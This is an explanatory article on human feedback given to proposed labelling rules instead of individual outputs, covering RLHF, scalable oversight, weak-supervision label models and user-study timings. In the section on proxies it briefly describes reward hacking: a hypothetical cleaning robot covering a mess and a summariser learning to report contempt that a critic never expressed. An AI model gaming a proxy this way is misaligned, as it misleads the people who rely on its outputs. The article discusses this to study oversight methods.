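# Human feedback on proposed rules instead of individual outputs, and the quality of the labels it produces

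## What people are asked to judge: examples, features, rules and principles

Most machine learning systems learn from examples paired with answers, called labels. A label might be "negative" for a film review that pans the film, or "response A is better" for a pair of chatbot replies. The people who supply labels are raters. They usually judge one example at a time, which is direct judgement. They can also judge a rule, meaning any general statement that assigns labels or scores to many cases. For example, a rater might accept the rule "a review that contains the word 'unwatchable' is negative", and a computer would then apply it to every review in a collection. A single verdict can produce hundreds of labels this way, and they can be wrong by the hundreds if the verdict is mistaken.

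### How raters supply labels

To train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, developers might have raters mark several thousand reviews as positive or negative. A learning algorithm adjusts the classifier until its output matches these labels as closely as it can, and the developers then test it on labelled reviews they held back. Wrong labels therefore harm both the training and the test.

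Language models need a different kind of label, because no short list of classes captures what makes an answer good. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the standard method, describes three steps. Developers train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then show raters two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a numerical score. In the usual form of this model, known as Bradley–Terry, the scores r predict the raters' choices:

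P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training raises the score of the response that raters chose relative to the one they rejected. In the last step, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. The label only compares the two responses, so, as Lambert points out, raters can choose a wrong response if the alternative is worse.

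### Why direct judgement is slow and noisy

Reading takes time even when the question is easy. In *Interactive Weak Supervision*, Boecking, Neiswanger and colleagues (2020) timed people labelling IMDB film reviews. The median was 19 seconds per review and the mean was 24.3 seconds. At the mean rate, one rater would need about 170 hours to label the 25,000 reviews in the training set.

Chatbot responses can take longer to judge. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), raters needed just under a minute per item, on average, for a simple verdict on helpfulness or harmlessness. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), they needed 419 seconds to pick the better of two long answers to a deliberately hard query. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a price of $0.10 to $0.70 per labelled pair. Lambert estimates that a human preference in 2026 costs about $1, and sometimes more than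 $10, while a verdict from an AI model costs less than a cent. The two estimates for human labels probably measure different things, such as a small in-house team's costs and a vendor's prices.

The labels are also noisy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of the method to language models, raters who compared the same two summaries agreed 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Some of that increase may be conformity, but it suggests that much of the disagreement came from overlooked details or differing standards, and people can write down a shared standard once.

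Raters also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched an existing dataset for cases in which one person had scored nearly identical exchanges more than once. In about 20% of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In a second dataset, on harmful requests, a rater scored a request to override a reactor's safety controls at 100 for harm and a reworded version at 0. Averaging over many raters does not fully correct for this, because the less consistent raters in that dataset also rated harm about 13 points lower. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that people probably hold stable preferences where one response is plainly better than the other.

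### Scalable oversight

Researchers in AI safety treat the shortage of good human judgement as a problem in its own right, which they call scalable oversight. The term has two definitions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines it as getting safe behaviour with only limited access to the true objective. The paper gives the example of an office-cleaning robot, whose true objective might be how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the developers rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible.

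*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different difficulty, that of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. On such tasks, a rater with unlimited time might still get the answer wrong. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) derives the need for scalable oversight from both difficulties. Here, the term means supervising AI systems well with limited human effort, including on tasks that people cannot easily judge.

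The volume of AI output may currently be a more pressing problem than its complexity. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They argue that there will be too much code for human reviewers to check long before the code exceeds what an expert could understand.

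Some remedies keep the rater's task the same but give the rater help. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on work at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) describes an AI assistant that researches the facts in a response and gives the rater a report. The rater still judges the response, and may trust the assistant too much. Bridgers describes how assistance can make raters more accurate overall, but less accurate than they would be alone in cases where the assistant is wrong.

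Another remedy is to change what the person judges. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people who are not programmers steer the requirements for a piece of software because they lack the expertise to review the finished code. Asking people to judge rules is another such change. Amodei and colleagues, who introduced the term "scalable oversight", listed a similar idea among possible approaches: a system that asks its users for "rules that each generate many weak labels".

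How much scalable oversight is used in practice depends on how it is defined. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. But Lambert reports that Anthropic trains its Claude models with constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs by written principles. That appears to count as scalable oversight under the 2016 definition, which covers any method that makes limited human attention go further.

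### From a single review to a constitution

People can judge items that range from specific to general. The most specific is a single example. If a rater reads one film review and decides that the critic disliked the film, that judgment labels only that review.

A feature is a property that many examples share, such as the presence of the word "unwatchable". The rater says that the word signals a negative review, and the learning algorithm sets how much weight to give it. This practice goes back at least to work by Druck, Settles and McCallum in 2009, and Boecking and colleagues describe it as related to their own.

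A labelling function turns the hint into an instruction. It is a rule in executable form that gives an example a label or abstains. If 1 stands for positive, −1 for negative and 0 for no label, the rule "contains 'unwatchable', so negative" is the function

λ(x) = −1 if review x contains "unwatchable", and 0 otherwise.

Such a rule can be described by its coverage and its accuracy. Coverage is the share of examples on which it gives a label, P(λ(x) ≠ 0). Accuracy is the share of its labels that are right, P(λ(x) = y | λ(x) ≠ 0), where y is the true label. Suppose that 200 of 25,000 reviews contain the word "unwatchable" and that 184 of those 200 are negative. The rule then has a coverage of 0.8% and an accuracy of 92%, and the other 24,800 reviews still have no label. (These figures are invented, but "unwatchable" was among the most accurate of the words that people approved in the study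 by Boecking and colleagues.) A computer can find the coverage by counting, but it cannot find the accuracy without the true labels, which are missing, so a person is asked to judge the rule.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring a response, each a requirement written in ordinary language. For example, a rubric for a language model's summaries of film reviews might include "the summary makes clear that the critic found the film unwatchable". Matching words is not enough to check this criterion, because "she could not sit through it" should also count. Another language model, the verifier, usually interprets the criteria. They differ widely in how much interpretation they need. One rubric that Lambert reproduces, for a request to suggest exhibits to a museum, requires both exactly five artifacts and a sense of intrigue and mystery.

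The top level is a constitution, a short set of written principles that a language model uses to compare or criticise outputs. For the listings page, one principle might be "prefer the summary that is more faithful to the critic's opinion". This principle does not mention any particular film or word, and a model can apply it to every pair of summaries.

A criterion worded in general terms does not always apply to more cases. Lambert explains that developers generally write a separate rubric for each prompt, so a criterion in rich language may apply only to the responses to one request, while a crude keyword can be applied to a whole archive. A general principle also leaves more open to interpretation. Two people who both approve of "faithful" may have different summaries in mind, and the model that applies the word will have to use one interpretation or the other.

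### Scoring by a rule, approving a rule, writing a rule

Three arrangements all involve people and rules, and published work describes them in similar terms although they put the human effort in different places.

In the most familiar arrangement, a person scores outputs by a rule that somebody has already fixed. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this with choosing the better of two outputs. The researchers recruited 51 lawyers for 30 legal tasks and had a model produce work at three intended levels of quality. Scoring by an expert-written rubric took a median of 4.73 minutes, and choosing between two outputs took 1.92. The choices also recovered the intended order much better, with a mean rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150. The gap was smaller for individual judgements, where the choices favoured the better output 66.9% of the time and the rubric scores did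 so 54.2% of the time. The better outputs also tended to be longer, and the researchers estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for them was associated with length.

A rule doesn't save labour or remove disagreement when people must still apply it themselves. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), two groups of people separately judged whether fixed responses met individual rubric items, and their answers matched on 90.44% of the items.

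In rule approval, a person judges the rule and a machine applies it. Boecking and colleagues used a program to generate thousands of keyword rules and asked people which ones were useful. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), analysts chose between two anonymised rubrics for the same financial query, one written by experts and one by a machine. People can also edit the rules they review. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents on PowerPoint tasks, language models drafted the rubrics and six experts revised them in two rounds. Developing the rubrics took about 150 hours of human work.

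The last option is for people to write the rule from scratch. In *HelpBench* (2026), which tests advice on privacy and safety, researchers drafted a rubric for each question, tried it on a response, and kept rewording the criteria until a model's scores stopped moving closer to their own. Keyword rules are hard to write for a different reason. Boecking and colleagues give the example of sorting posts from internet discussion groups. Someone may realise that Salman Rushdie's name would pick out posts on atheism, but only after happening to read a post about him. People also run short of good ideas after the first few.

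One proposal is therefore to have a program suggest the rules and people judge them. Lambert gives a similar reason for the success of preference data, which is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Whether the same holds for rules needs to be tested. The case for judging rules as a form of oversight depends on having people approve them, a practice that should be compared with scoring and writing.

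### Two claims and a worry

Supporters of rule approval claim that it takes less human effort than direct judgement. In the invented example above, one verdict on "unwatchable" labels 200 reviews, which would take a rater about 80 minutes to read. A fair comparison should also include the verdicts spent on bad rules, the work of choosing what kind of rule to generate, and the reviews that no approved rule covers.

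The other claim is that approval is more reliable. This can mean that raters agree with each other about rules, that the same rater would give the same verdict next month, or that the resulting labels are correct. Raters could all agree on a bad rule, so the labels must be tested separately. Direct judgement provides a baseline. The people who labelled film reviews for Boecking and colleagues got about 9% of them wrong, assuming the original ratings are correct, so a single keyword rule has to be right more than 91% of the time to do better on the reviews it labels. Verdicts on general principles may also be no more stable than verdicts on outputs. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their criticism to the principles behind constitutional AI, arguing that people answer questions on which they have no settled view.

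A rule can mislead because it is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the target that people care about. "Contains 'unwatchable'" stands in for "the critic disliked the film", but it gives the wrong answer for a review that begins "I expected an unwatchable sequel and had a wonderful evening". Direct judgement has this problem too, and Lambert also calls preference data a proxy. But a rule repeats its mistake on every review of the same kind, unlike a tired rater who misreads one. The gap between proxy and target widens when a model learns from the proxy. Amodei and colleagues describe a hypothetical cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it covers a mess with something it cannot see through. A summariser rewarded whenever a verifier found strong criticism in its summary could likewise learn to report contempt for films that the critic had enjoyed.

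## How a verdict on one rule becomes thousands of labels

A person who approves the rule "contains 'unwatchable', so negative" labels a few hundred reviews and leaves the rest unlabelled. More rules label more reviews, but two rules sometimes give the same review contradictory labels. Before a classifier can learn from these labels, developers need a way to settle the contradictions and deal with the reviews that no rule covers. The usual method comes from *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016), in which people write the rules themselves. Boecking and colleagues apply the same method after having people judge proposed rules. They call this interactive weak supervision, "weak" being the field's word for labels that take little effort to produce and are partly wrong.

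### From rules to votes

In data programming, a computer applies every rule, or labelling function, to every unlabelled example and records the outputs in a table with a row for each example and a column for each rule. Each output is 1, −1 or 0.

A few rules can produce a very large training set. Ratner and colleagues used 40 rules for finding relations between entities in news articles to produce a training set of 2.03 million examples. They used seven rules for finding interactions between genes in scientific papers to produce one of 129,000. Most examples had no label, because the 40 rules covered about 29% of the candidates and the seven covered less than 8%.

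Before data programming, the same researchers and their collaborators handled contradictions with scripts that went through the rules in order and took the first label they found. The labels then depended on the order, and the researchers often spent weeks or more tuning these scripts. A majority vote avoids the ordering problem, but it counts a rule that is right 60% of the time as heavily as one that is right 90% of the time. Weighting each rule by its accuracy would be better, but the accuracies are unknown because the true labels are missing.

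### Estimating accuracy without true labels

A label model is a statistical model that estimates those accuracies from the table of votes alone. In the simplest version, each rule i votes on an example with probability βᵢ and, when it votes, is right with probability αᵢ. The true label is a hidden variable, the two classes are equally common, and the rules make mistakes independently of one another. The computer searches for the values of αᵢ and βᵢ that make the table of votes most probable.

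It may seem surprising that this can work. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, give a version of the calculation that is short enough to do by hand. Take three rules that vote on every review, and rescale each accuracy to a = 2α − 1, so that a perfect rule has a = 1 and a coin flip has a = 0. If the rules err independently, then for any two of them

(share of reviews on which they agree) − (share on which they disagree) = a₁ × a₂

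The left-hand side needs no true labels. Three rules form three pairs, so there are three equations for three unknowns. Write E₁₂ for the difference between rules 1 and 2, and so on for the other pairs. The solution for the first rule is

|a₁| = √(E₁₂ × E₁₃ / E₂₃)

Suppose that rules 1 and 2 agree on 66% of reviews, rules 1 and 3 on 58%, and rules 2 and 3 on 54% (invented figures). Subtracting each pair's disagreement rate from its agreement rate gives 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. The formula then gives a₁ = √(0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08) = 0.8, which is an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 70% for rule 2 and 60% for rule 3.

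The formula does not determine the sign. Three rules with accuracies of 10%, 30% and 40% would agree with each other exactly as often as rules with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60%. Fu and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the rules are better than random on average. Even a crude human verdict that a rule beats chance is very useful here, because the agreement rates cannot establish that.

Once the label model has the accuracies, it turns them into weights. With two classes, the best weight for a rule with accuracy α is ln(α / (1 − α)), which is 2.20 for the rule with 90% accuracy, 0.85 for the one with 70% and 0.41 for the one with 60%. If the first rule votes negative on a review and the other two vote positive, a majority vote would label the review positive, but the weighted votes add up to −0.94, which corresponds to a 72% chance that the review is negative. The label model records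 that probability instead of a simple positive or negative label.

Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), who introduced Snorkel, the first complete software system for data programming, showed that learned weights improve most on a majority vote when examples receive a moderate number of votes. If few examples get more than one vote, there are few disagreements to settle, and if every example gets a great many, the majority will nearly always be right, provided the average rule beats chance. In five of their applications, the learned weights improved label accuracy over a majority vote by 0.1 to 7.0 percentage points.

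More elaborate label models have done less well in later tests. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of combining votes on harder tasks, with more classes or very uneven class sizes. Majority vote and Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979, did best. On a set of contract terms where over 90% of the examples belong to one class, the software that Fu and colleagues built on their three-rule method was hardly better than using no rules. All of the classifiers had further training on hand-labelled examples, which may have hidden some differences between the label models. Still, a developer with a decent set of rules should probably try majority vote first.

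Labelling functions can also vote on evidence other than keywords. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) uses a label model to find wrong answers in benchmarks that test whether AI systems can turn questions into database queries. Several AI agents each write a query, and labelling functions compare the results with the benchmark's official answer, then vote "correct" or "incorrect" or abstain. The whole system reached an F1 of 0.919 on 298 hand-checked tasks, compared with 0.890 for a majority vote of four agents. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, and recall, the share of items needing a flag that got one.) The system does more than weight the votes, so the improvement can't all be credited to the label model. Zhou and colleagues estimate that 37% of the official answers in one widely used benchmark are wrong.

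### Reaching examples that no rule covers

The last step is to train an ordinary classifier on the probabilistic labels. The training penalty is an average over the possible labels, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the usual penalty for departing from a single label. For the review with a 72% chance of being negative, it is 0.72 times the penalty for missing a negative plus 0.28 times the penalty for missing a positive. The classifier therefore learns more from examples where the label model gives one label a high probability.

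This classifier uses the whole example, so it can classify examples that no rule covers. In the Snorkel experiments, Ratner and colleagues wrote 33 rules for spotting sentences in which a chemical causes a disease. None of them labeled the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration", but the neural network trained on the rules' labels correctly identified it as a case of magnesium causing the disease. The network had presumably learned other words that tend to appear alongside the ones in the rules.

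Across four tasks of this kind, the classifier's recall was 43% higher on average than the label model's. On the chemical task, recall rose from 30.4% to 54.3%, but precision fell from 52.3% to 38.8%. On another task, finding married couples in news articles, the classifier did slightly worse than the label model on both measures. The classifier can also use a different kind of data from the rules. For chest X-rays, the researchers wrote rules that labeled each case from the radiologist's text report, then used those labels to train a classifier on the images alone. It scored 72.0 on a measure of ranking quality, where 50 is chance, compared with 76.2 for a classifier trained on hand labels.

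To bring the expected error within ε of the best achievable, ordinary training needs a number of hand-labelled examples that grows roughly as 1/ε². Ratner and colleagues also proved that, under their conditions, data programming needs about the same number of examples, but they can be unlabelled, and the number of rules can stay fixed. People can then improve the classifier by collecting more raw text, without any further labelling.

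One condition of the proof is that, once the rules' votes are known, the rest of the example carries no information about the true label. This is hard to reconcile with the magnesium sentence. If the condition held, the text of an example on which every rule abstains would be no help, and the classifier could do no better than guess the more common class. The method is therefore useful in practice partly because this assumption is false. The theorem explains why more raw text should help, but the evidence that the classifier works on examples that no rule covers comes from experiments.

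### Asking a person to judge proposed rules

Like Boecking and colleagues, other researchers have had people judge proposed rules. *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?* (2023) lists two systems, Witan and Darwin, in which users verify candidate rules. In *DALL* (2026), the program recommends labelling functions that a user can apply with one click.

In interactive weak supervision, people start by choosing a rule family, which is a template with blanks that the program fills in to propose rules. For text, the template is "if the review contains this word, give it this label". The program lists every word in the collection, drops the very rare and very common ones, and pairs each remaining word with a label. Boecking and colleagues also tried longer phrases but saw no significant change in the results.

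The person then sees one rule at a time and answers whether it is useful, meaning that it labels the reviews it applies to better than chance. They are instructed to consider the rule by itself first, but they can look at four randomly chosen reviews that contain the word. They can also mark an answer as uncertain, which makes it count half, or say that they don't know.

Nobody could judge thousands of rules like this, so the program learns to predict the person's verdicts. It trains 50 small neural networks, each on a different random resample of the verdicts so far. Each network's input is the rule's column in the table of votes, compressed from one number per review to 150 numbers. The input doesn't include the word itself, so the networks treat two words as similar if they produce similar patterns of votes across the collection. Each network outputs the probability that the person would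 approve the rule. The 50 outputs should be close together if the person has already judged similar rules, and more scattered otherwise. The program uses their mean, μ, as its estimate of the rule's accuracy and their standard deviation, σ, as a measure of the uncertainty in that estimate.

The theory requires only that more accurate rules are more likely to win approval. In the experiments, the researchers took a shortcut and treated a rule's chance of approval as its accuracy, so a rule that is right 70% of the time would win approval 70% of the time. A perfect rater who followed the instructions would instead approve every rule with accuracy above 50% and reject every rule below it. The researchers report that the shortcut worked well in practice, and that the results changed little when they moved the cut-off for accepting a rule.

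The program also needs some help to start. Its first eight questions cover four rules that the researchers already knew to be between 70% and 75% accurate, and four picked at random. A team with no labels would need another way to find four rules that accurate.

### Choosing the next question

After each verdict, the program retrains the networks and decides which rule to show next. One way is to ask about the rule whose status is most in doubt. Let r be the accuracy that a rule must exceed to be worth using, which Boecking and colleagues set at 0.7. The program gives each remaining rule a score, called the straddle function:

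1.96σ − |μ − r|

It then shows the person the rule with the highest score. The first term raises the score when the rule's accuracy is more uncertain, and the second lowers it when the estimated accuracy is further from the cut-off. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval of a normal distribution, so a positive score means that the cut-off lies inside the range of plausible accuracies.

Three invented rules show the effect. The first has μ = 0.95 and σ = 0.02, and scores −0.21 because its estimate is clearly above the cut-off. The second has μ = 0.68 and σ = 0.10, and scores 0.18. The third has μ = 0.50 and σ = 0.20, and scores 0.19. The program would ask about the third rule because its estimate is the least certain, even though the second rule's estimate is closer to the cut-off.

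The other way is to show the person the rule they are most likely to approve, which is the one with the highest μ. The program learns less about doubtful cases this way, but it collects approved rules faster. The better choice depends on what the developers intend to do with rules that nobody has reviewed, and Boecking and colleagues distinguish three settings.

| Setting | Rules that may label data | Next rule shown to the person |
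|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | Every rule with μ above r, whether or not a person has seen it | Highest straddle score |
| Bounded | A fixed number of those rules, ranked by (2μ − 1) × coverage | Highest straddle score |
| Validated | Only rules that a person has seen and approved | Highest predicted chance of approval |

In the unbounded setting, a person's verdicts on 200 rules train the networks, which then accept perhaps hundreds more, and all the accepted rules label the reviews. The bounded setting works the same way but limits the number of rules, for instance to save computing time. In either setting, mistakenly accepting one bad rule can therefore lead the networks to accept similar ones.

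The validated setting prevents this. Boecking and colleagues suggest it for cases where security or legal considerations require an expert to inspect every rule. It is also the only one of the three settings that fits the plain meaning of human approval, since anyone who questions a label can trace it to rules that a person accepted. Its coverage is limited, however, because 200 questions yield at most 200 rules. Some of those may add little that is new, since the program keeps choosing rules that look like earlier successes. The researchers used the validated setting when people judged keywords, but they used the unbounded setting for image rules because each one covered so little.

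### What the theorem guarantees

The bounded setting ranks rules by (2μ − 1) × coverage, and the reason lies in the paper's Theorem 3.1. It gives a lower bound on the probability that the label model labels an example correctly:

P(ŷᵢ = yᵢ*) ≥ 1 − exp( −(Σⱼ θⱼ(2αⱼ − 1)lⱼ)² / (2 Σⱼ θⱼ²) )

The symbols are as follows:

- yᵢ* is the true label of example i, and ŷᵢ is the label that the label model gives it.
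- The sums run over all the rules, j = 1 to m.
- αⱼ is the accuracy of rule j, and lⱼ is its coverage.
- θⱼ is the weight that the label model gives to its votes.

The label model adds up the weighted votes for each label and chooses the label with the larger total. Rule j votes with probability l, and when it votes, it is right with probability α. On average, it therefore adds θ(2α − 1)l to the correct label's lead. The model chooses the wrong label only if that lead falls short of its average by at least the sum of these contributions. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sum of independent, bounded quantities can stray that far from its average, and the theorem follows.

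The quantity (2α − 1)l is the number of right votes minus the number of wrong votes, per example in the collection. In the running example, "unwatchable" has 184 right votes and 16 wrong ones, a net gain of 168. If "boring" appears in 2,000 reviews and is right on only 1,500, its net gain is 1,000, so it ranks far higher despite being less accurate. The ranking stays the same if the weights are free to vary. The weights that make the bound as large as possible are proportional to (2α − 1)l, and the exponent then becomes −½ Σⱼ((2αⱼ − 1)lⱼ)². Each rule adds a separate term to the sum, so if there is room for only m rules, the best choice is the m with the largest values of (2α − 1)l.

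Boecking and colleagues advise against using a rule with 51% accuracy, even if it has wide coverage, because the label model only estimates the weights. If a rule is close to chance, a small estimation error could give it a negative weight, and the label model would then count its votes toward the opposite label. They therefore set r to 0.7 to leave a margin above 50%.

Some numbers help to show how much the theorem promises. Take 50 independent rules, each with an accuracy of 0.8, and give them equal weights. The bound simplifies to

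1 − exp(−m((2α − 1)l)² / 2)

If each rule votes on half the examples, the exponent is −50 × (0.6 × 0.5)² / 2 = −2.25, and the label model is right on at least 89% of the examples. If each rule votes on a tenth of the examples, the exponent is −0.09 and the bound drops to 9%, which is too low to be useful because a coin flip would be right half the time.

The labels can be good even when the bound is weak. With the same 50 rules, and counting ties as failures, the exact probability of a correct majority is about 99.9% at a coverage of 0.5 and about 88% at a coverage of 0.1. The bound is very loose when votes are sparse, and votes from keyword rules are extremely sparse. The keyword "unwatchable" has a coverage of 0.8% and an accuracy of 92%, and it would take about 100,000 independent rules like it to bring the bound back up to 0.89. For keyword rules, the theorem is therefore useful for deciding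 which rules to prefer, but its guarantee has almost no practical use. It also takes the weights as given, so it doesn't cover how well the label model learns them, and it doesn't apply directly to the final classifier.

### How well the assumptions hold

The theorem and the label model both assume that rules make independent mistakes, but rules of the same type often don't. If the 50 rules in the example were ten copies each of five rules, the bound at a coverage of 0.5 would fall from 0.89 to 0.20. Correlated mistakes can distort the estimated accuracies even more. Ratner and colleagues describe an extreme case in the Snorkel paper, with five rules that always vote alike and are right half the time, and five independent rules that are right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes independence will estimate that the identical rules are always right and the independent ones are right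 only half the time, because it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Snorkel can estimate which rules are correlated and adjust for the correlation. Boecking and colleagues assume independence for simplicity, although their raters approved pairs such as "wonderful" and "wonderfully". Another precaution is to draw rules from different kinds of evidence. Zhou and colleagues used AI agents from different companies, and rules that look at different aspects of a query. The average correlation between rules of different kinds was only 0.081. In their example, four agents that are each right 65% of the time would all be wrong about 1.5% of the time if they erred independently, but 35% of the time if they always made the same mistakes.

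Boecking and colleagues also assume that each rule is equally accurate on both classes. Taken literally, this assumption is false for every keyword rule in their text experiments. The rule for "unwatchable" can only label a review negative, so it is right on all 184 negative reviews that contain the word and wrong on all 16 positive ones. Zhou and colleagues call such rules unipolar, and call rules that can assign either label bipolar.

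The problem is less serious if the rules are balanced. Suppose the two classes are equally common, half the rules vote only positive and half only negative, and all have the same accuracy, coverage and weight. On a positive review, the positive rules then vote more often than the theorem's assumptions imply, and the negative rules vote only by mistake. These two effects cancel, so the average total is unchanged and the bound still holds. The bound no longer holds if a rater approves mostly negative words, because positive reviews then receive few correct votes but still regularly receive wrong ones. An approval process should therefore track how many rules it has for each class and how much they cover.

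The method also depends on raters being more likely to approve a rule the more accurate it is. Raters may misjudge a rule if they consider what a word means and not how reviewers use it. The word "redeeming" sounds like praise, but it was among the most accurate rules for negative film reviews that people approved, presumably because reviewers write that a film has no redeeming features. A rater who missed this would reject an accurate rule. In the unbounded and bounded settings, the networks would also learn the mistake. They have access only to the verdicts and not to the truth, so they will reproduce any consistent blind spot in rules that the rater never saw.

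Even an attentive rater has to give one verdict on a rule whose accuracy varies across the data. *Nemo* (Hsieh, Zhang and Ratner, 2022) gives the example of "funny", which is a good sign in a film review and a bad one in a food review. In a test of 100 rules on Amazon reviews, the rules were generally less accurate on reviews that were less similar to the ones that inspired them. Restricting each rule to reviews similar to its source improved the final classifier by 11% on average. Rules that a program generates from a template have no source review, so this method can't be applied to them directly. Developers could instead ask for separate verdicts on films and food, though this would mean asking more questions.

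Finally, the method needs a family of rules that people can read. Keywords are easy to read, but for photographs Boecking and colleagues had to build rules out of similarity. Each rule gives the same label to a cluster of similar images, and the rater looks at samples from the cluster to see whether they belong together. The researchers acknowledge that some tasks and types of data may have no rule family that is both readable and accurate.

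If people can't judge rules by reading them, the rules have to be selected some other way. In *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) generate some rules with language models and others by training small classifiers on word statistics. Each classifier labels an example only when it is confident enough, and a person can't tell by inspecting it whether it beats chance. The program therefore tests the rules on a small set of hand-labelled examples and discards the poor ones. Together, the remaining rules covered 98.9% of examples on average, far more than keyword rules usually cover. But this method has people judge a few individual examples instead of approving the rules.

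## What experiments found when people judged rules: time, effort and accuracy

The claim that rules are cheaper and more reliable to judge than examples has four parts, and any of them could fail on its own:

- A verdict on a rule takes less time than a verdict on an example.
- People can train an equally good classifier with fewer verdicts on rules than on examples.
- Preparing rules for people to judge costs less than the verdicts save.
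- People are at least as likely to be right about a rule as about an example.

Claims about time and error need to be tested with real people, but many experiments don't use any. *Rule Writing or Annotation*, an early comparison of the two kinds of work, criticizes most published work on active learning for simulating an annotator who always agrees with the official labels. (In active learning, a program chooses which examples a person should label next, usually those it is least certain about.) The researchers had seven computer science students label sentences in real time. The students had to wait about three minutes for each new batch, a delay that simulations leave out.

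### Marking words instead of documents

Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, asked eight people, mostly graduate students, to judge words and documents for five tasks, such as telling baseball posts from hockey posts and picking out news stories about Hurricane Mitch. For each task, the researchers used the true labels of the whole collection to find the 20 words or short phrases that best predicted those labels. They mixed these with much weaker predictors and showed them one at a time to the participants, who marked each as relevant or not. The participants then labelled whole documents.

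Marking a word took 2.82 seconds on average, while labelling a document took 14.31, about five times as long. The participants found 65% of the 20 most predictive words, and 58% of the words they marked as relevant were in that top 20. A classifier trained on 50 labelled documents, which would take a person about 12 minutes to label, found only 38% of the top 20 words, and 35% of the words it chose were in the top 20. The participants rated documents easier to judge than words, at 4.2 against 3.8 on a scale where 5 means very easy. People who knew little about a topic found the words very hard to judge.

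The researchers then gave these imperfect verdicts on words to a learning program. After seven labelled documents, the verdicts raised the program's F1 from 0.04 to 0.60 on the Hurricane Mitch task and from 0.49 to 0.60 on the baseball and hockey task.

These comparisons count only the documents. In each round, the program also presented ten words, which together take twice as long to judge as the round's single document. Seven documents and five rounds of words would take about four minutes. Labelling 22 documents and no words would take a little over five, and it produced a better classifier on four of the five tasks. The exception was Hurricane Mitch, where 22 documents gave an F1 of only 0.08. With the time for words included, marking words was a large gain on Hurricane Mitch, where a name is nearly enough to determine the label, but it was not clearly better than labelling more documents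 on the other tasks.

In *Active Learning by Labeling Features* (Druck, Settles and McCallum, 2009), people labelled individual words, which is closer to approving a rule. One task was to divide apartment advertisements into fields such as rent and contact details, and a person might label the word "call" as a sign of contact details. Labelling a word took 4 seconds and skipping one took 2. Labelling a full advertisement took 0.7 seconds per word, or about 80 seconds for one of average length. In a simulation based on these timings, ten minutes of labelling words gave 74.6% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for the best method that used labelled advertisements.

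Three people then tried each method for ten minutes, one on advertisements and two on lists of research references. All three trained a better model by labelling words, though three people are too few to show how large the advantage usually is. They spent more time waiting than working, because the program took three to six minutes to retrain between two-minute rounds.

### Nine people judging keyword rules

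The user study by Boecking and colleagues tests rule approval more directly, because people judged complete rules instead of single words. Nine people with a computer science background took part. Judging a rule took a median of 4.2 seconds for Amazon product reviews and 3.2 seconds for IMDB film reviews. Labelling one review took a median of 7.9 seconds for Amazon and 19 seconds for IMDB.

The researchers trained a classifier from 200 verdicts on rules and measured how well it ranked positive reviews above negative ones. To reach the same score, active learning needed about 600 labelled reviews on Amazon and more than 1,000 on IMDB. Multiplying these counts by the mean time per verdict gives the total human effort. (The mean is the right figure for a total because it includes the few very slow verdicts, which hardly affect the median.)

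| Dataset | Judging rules | Total | Labelling reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 × 8.3 s | 28 minutes | 600 × 10.3 s | 103 minutes |
| IMDB | 200 × 6.0 s | 20 minutes | more than 1,000 × 24.3 s | more than 6.7 hours |

Judging rules took less than a third of the time needed to label individual reviews on Amazon, and about a twentieth on IMDB. On Amazon, judging a rule was only about 20% quicker than labeling a review, so most of the saving came from needing a third as many judgments. On IMDB, each judgment was four times as quick as a label, and people needed at most a fifth as many. Film reviews take longer to read than product reviews, but a keyword takes about the same time to judge however long the review is.

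In some ways, the comparison favours active learning. Its labels came from a simulated rater that made no mistakes, but people mislabelled about 2% of the Amazon reviews and 9% of the IMDB reviews. Active learning also selects the reviews that are hardest for the classifier, and these would probably take a person longer than average to label. On the other hand, the classifier learned only from counts of the words in each review. One built on a pretrained language model would probably need far fewer labelled reviews, which could narrow the gap.

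### When a rule takes longer to judge

By the same figures, labelling reviews would be quicker than judging rules if each rule took more than 31 seconds to judge on Amazon, or more than about two minutes on IMDB.

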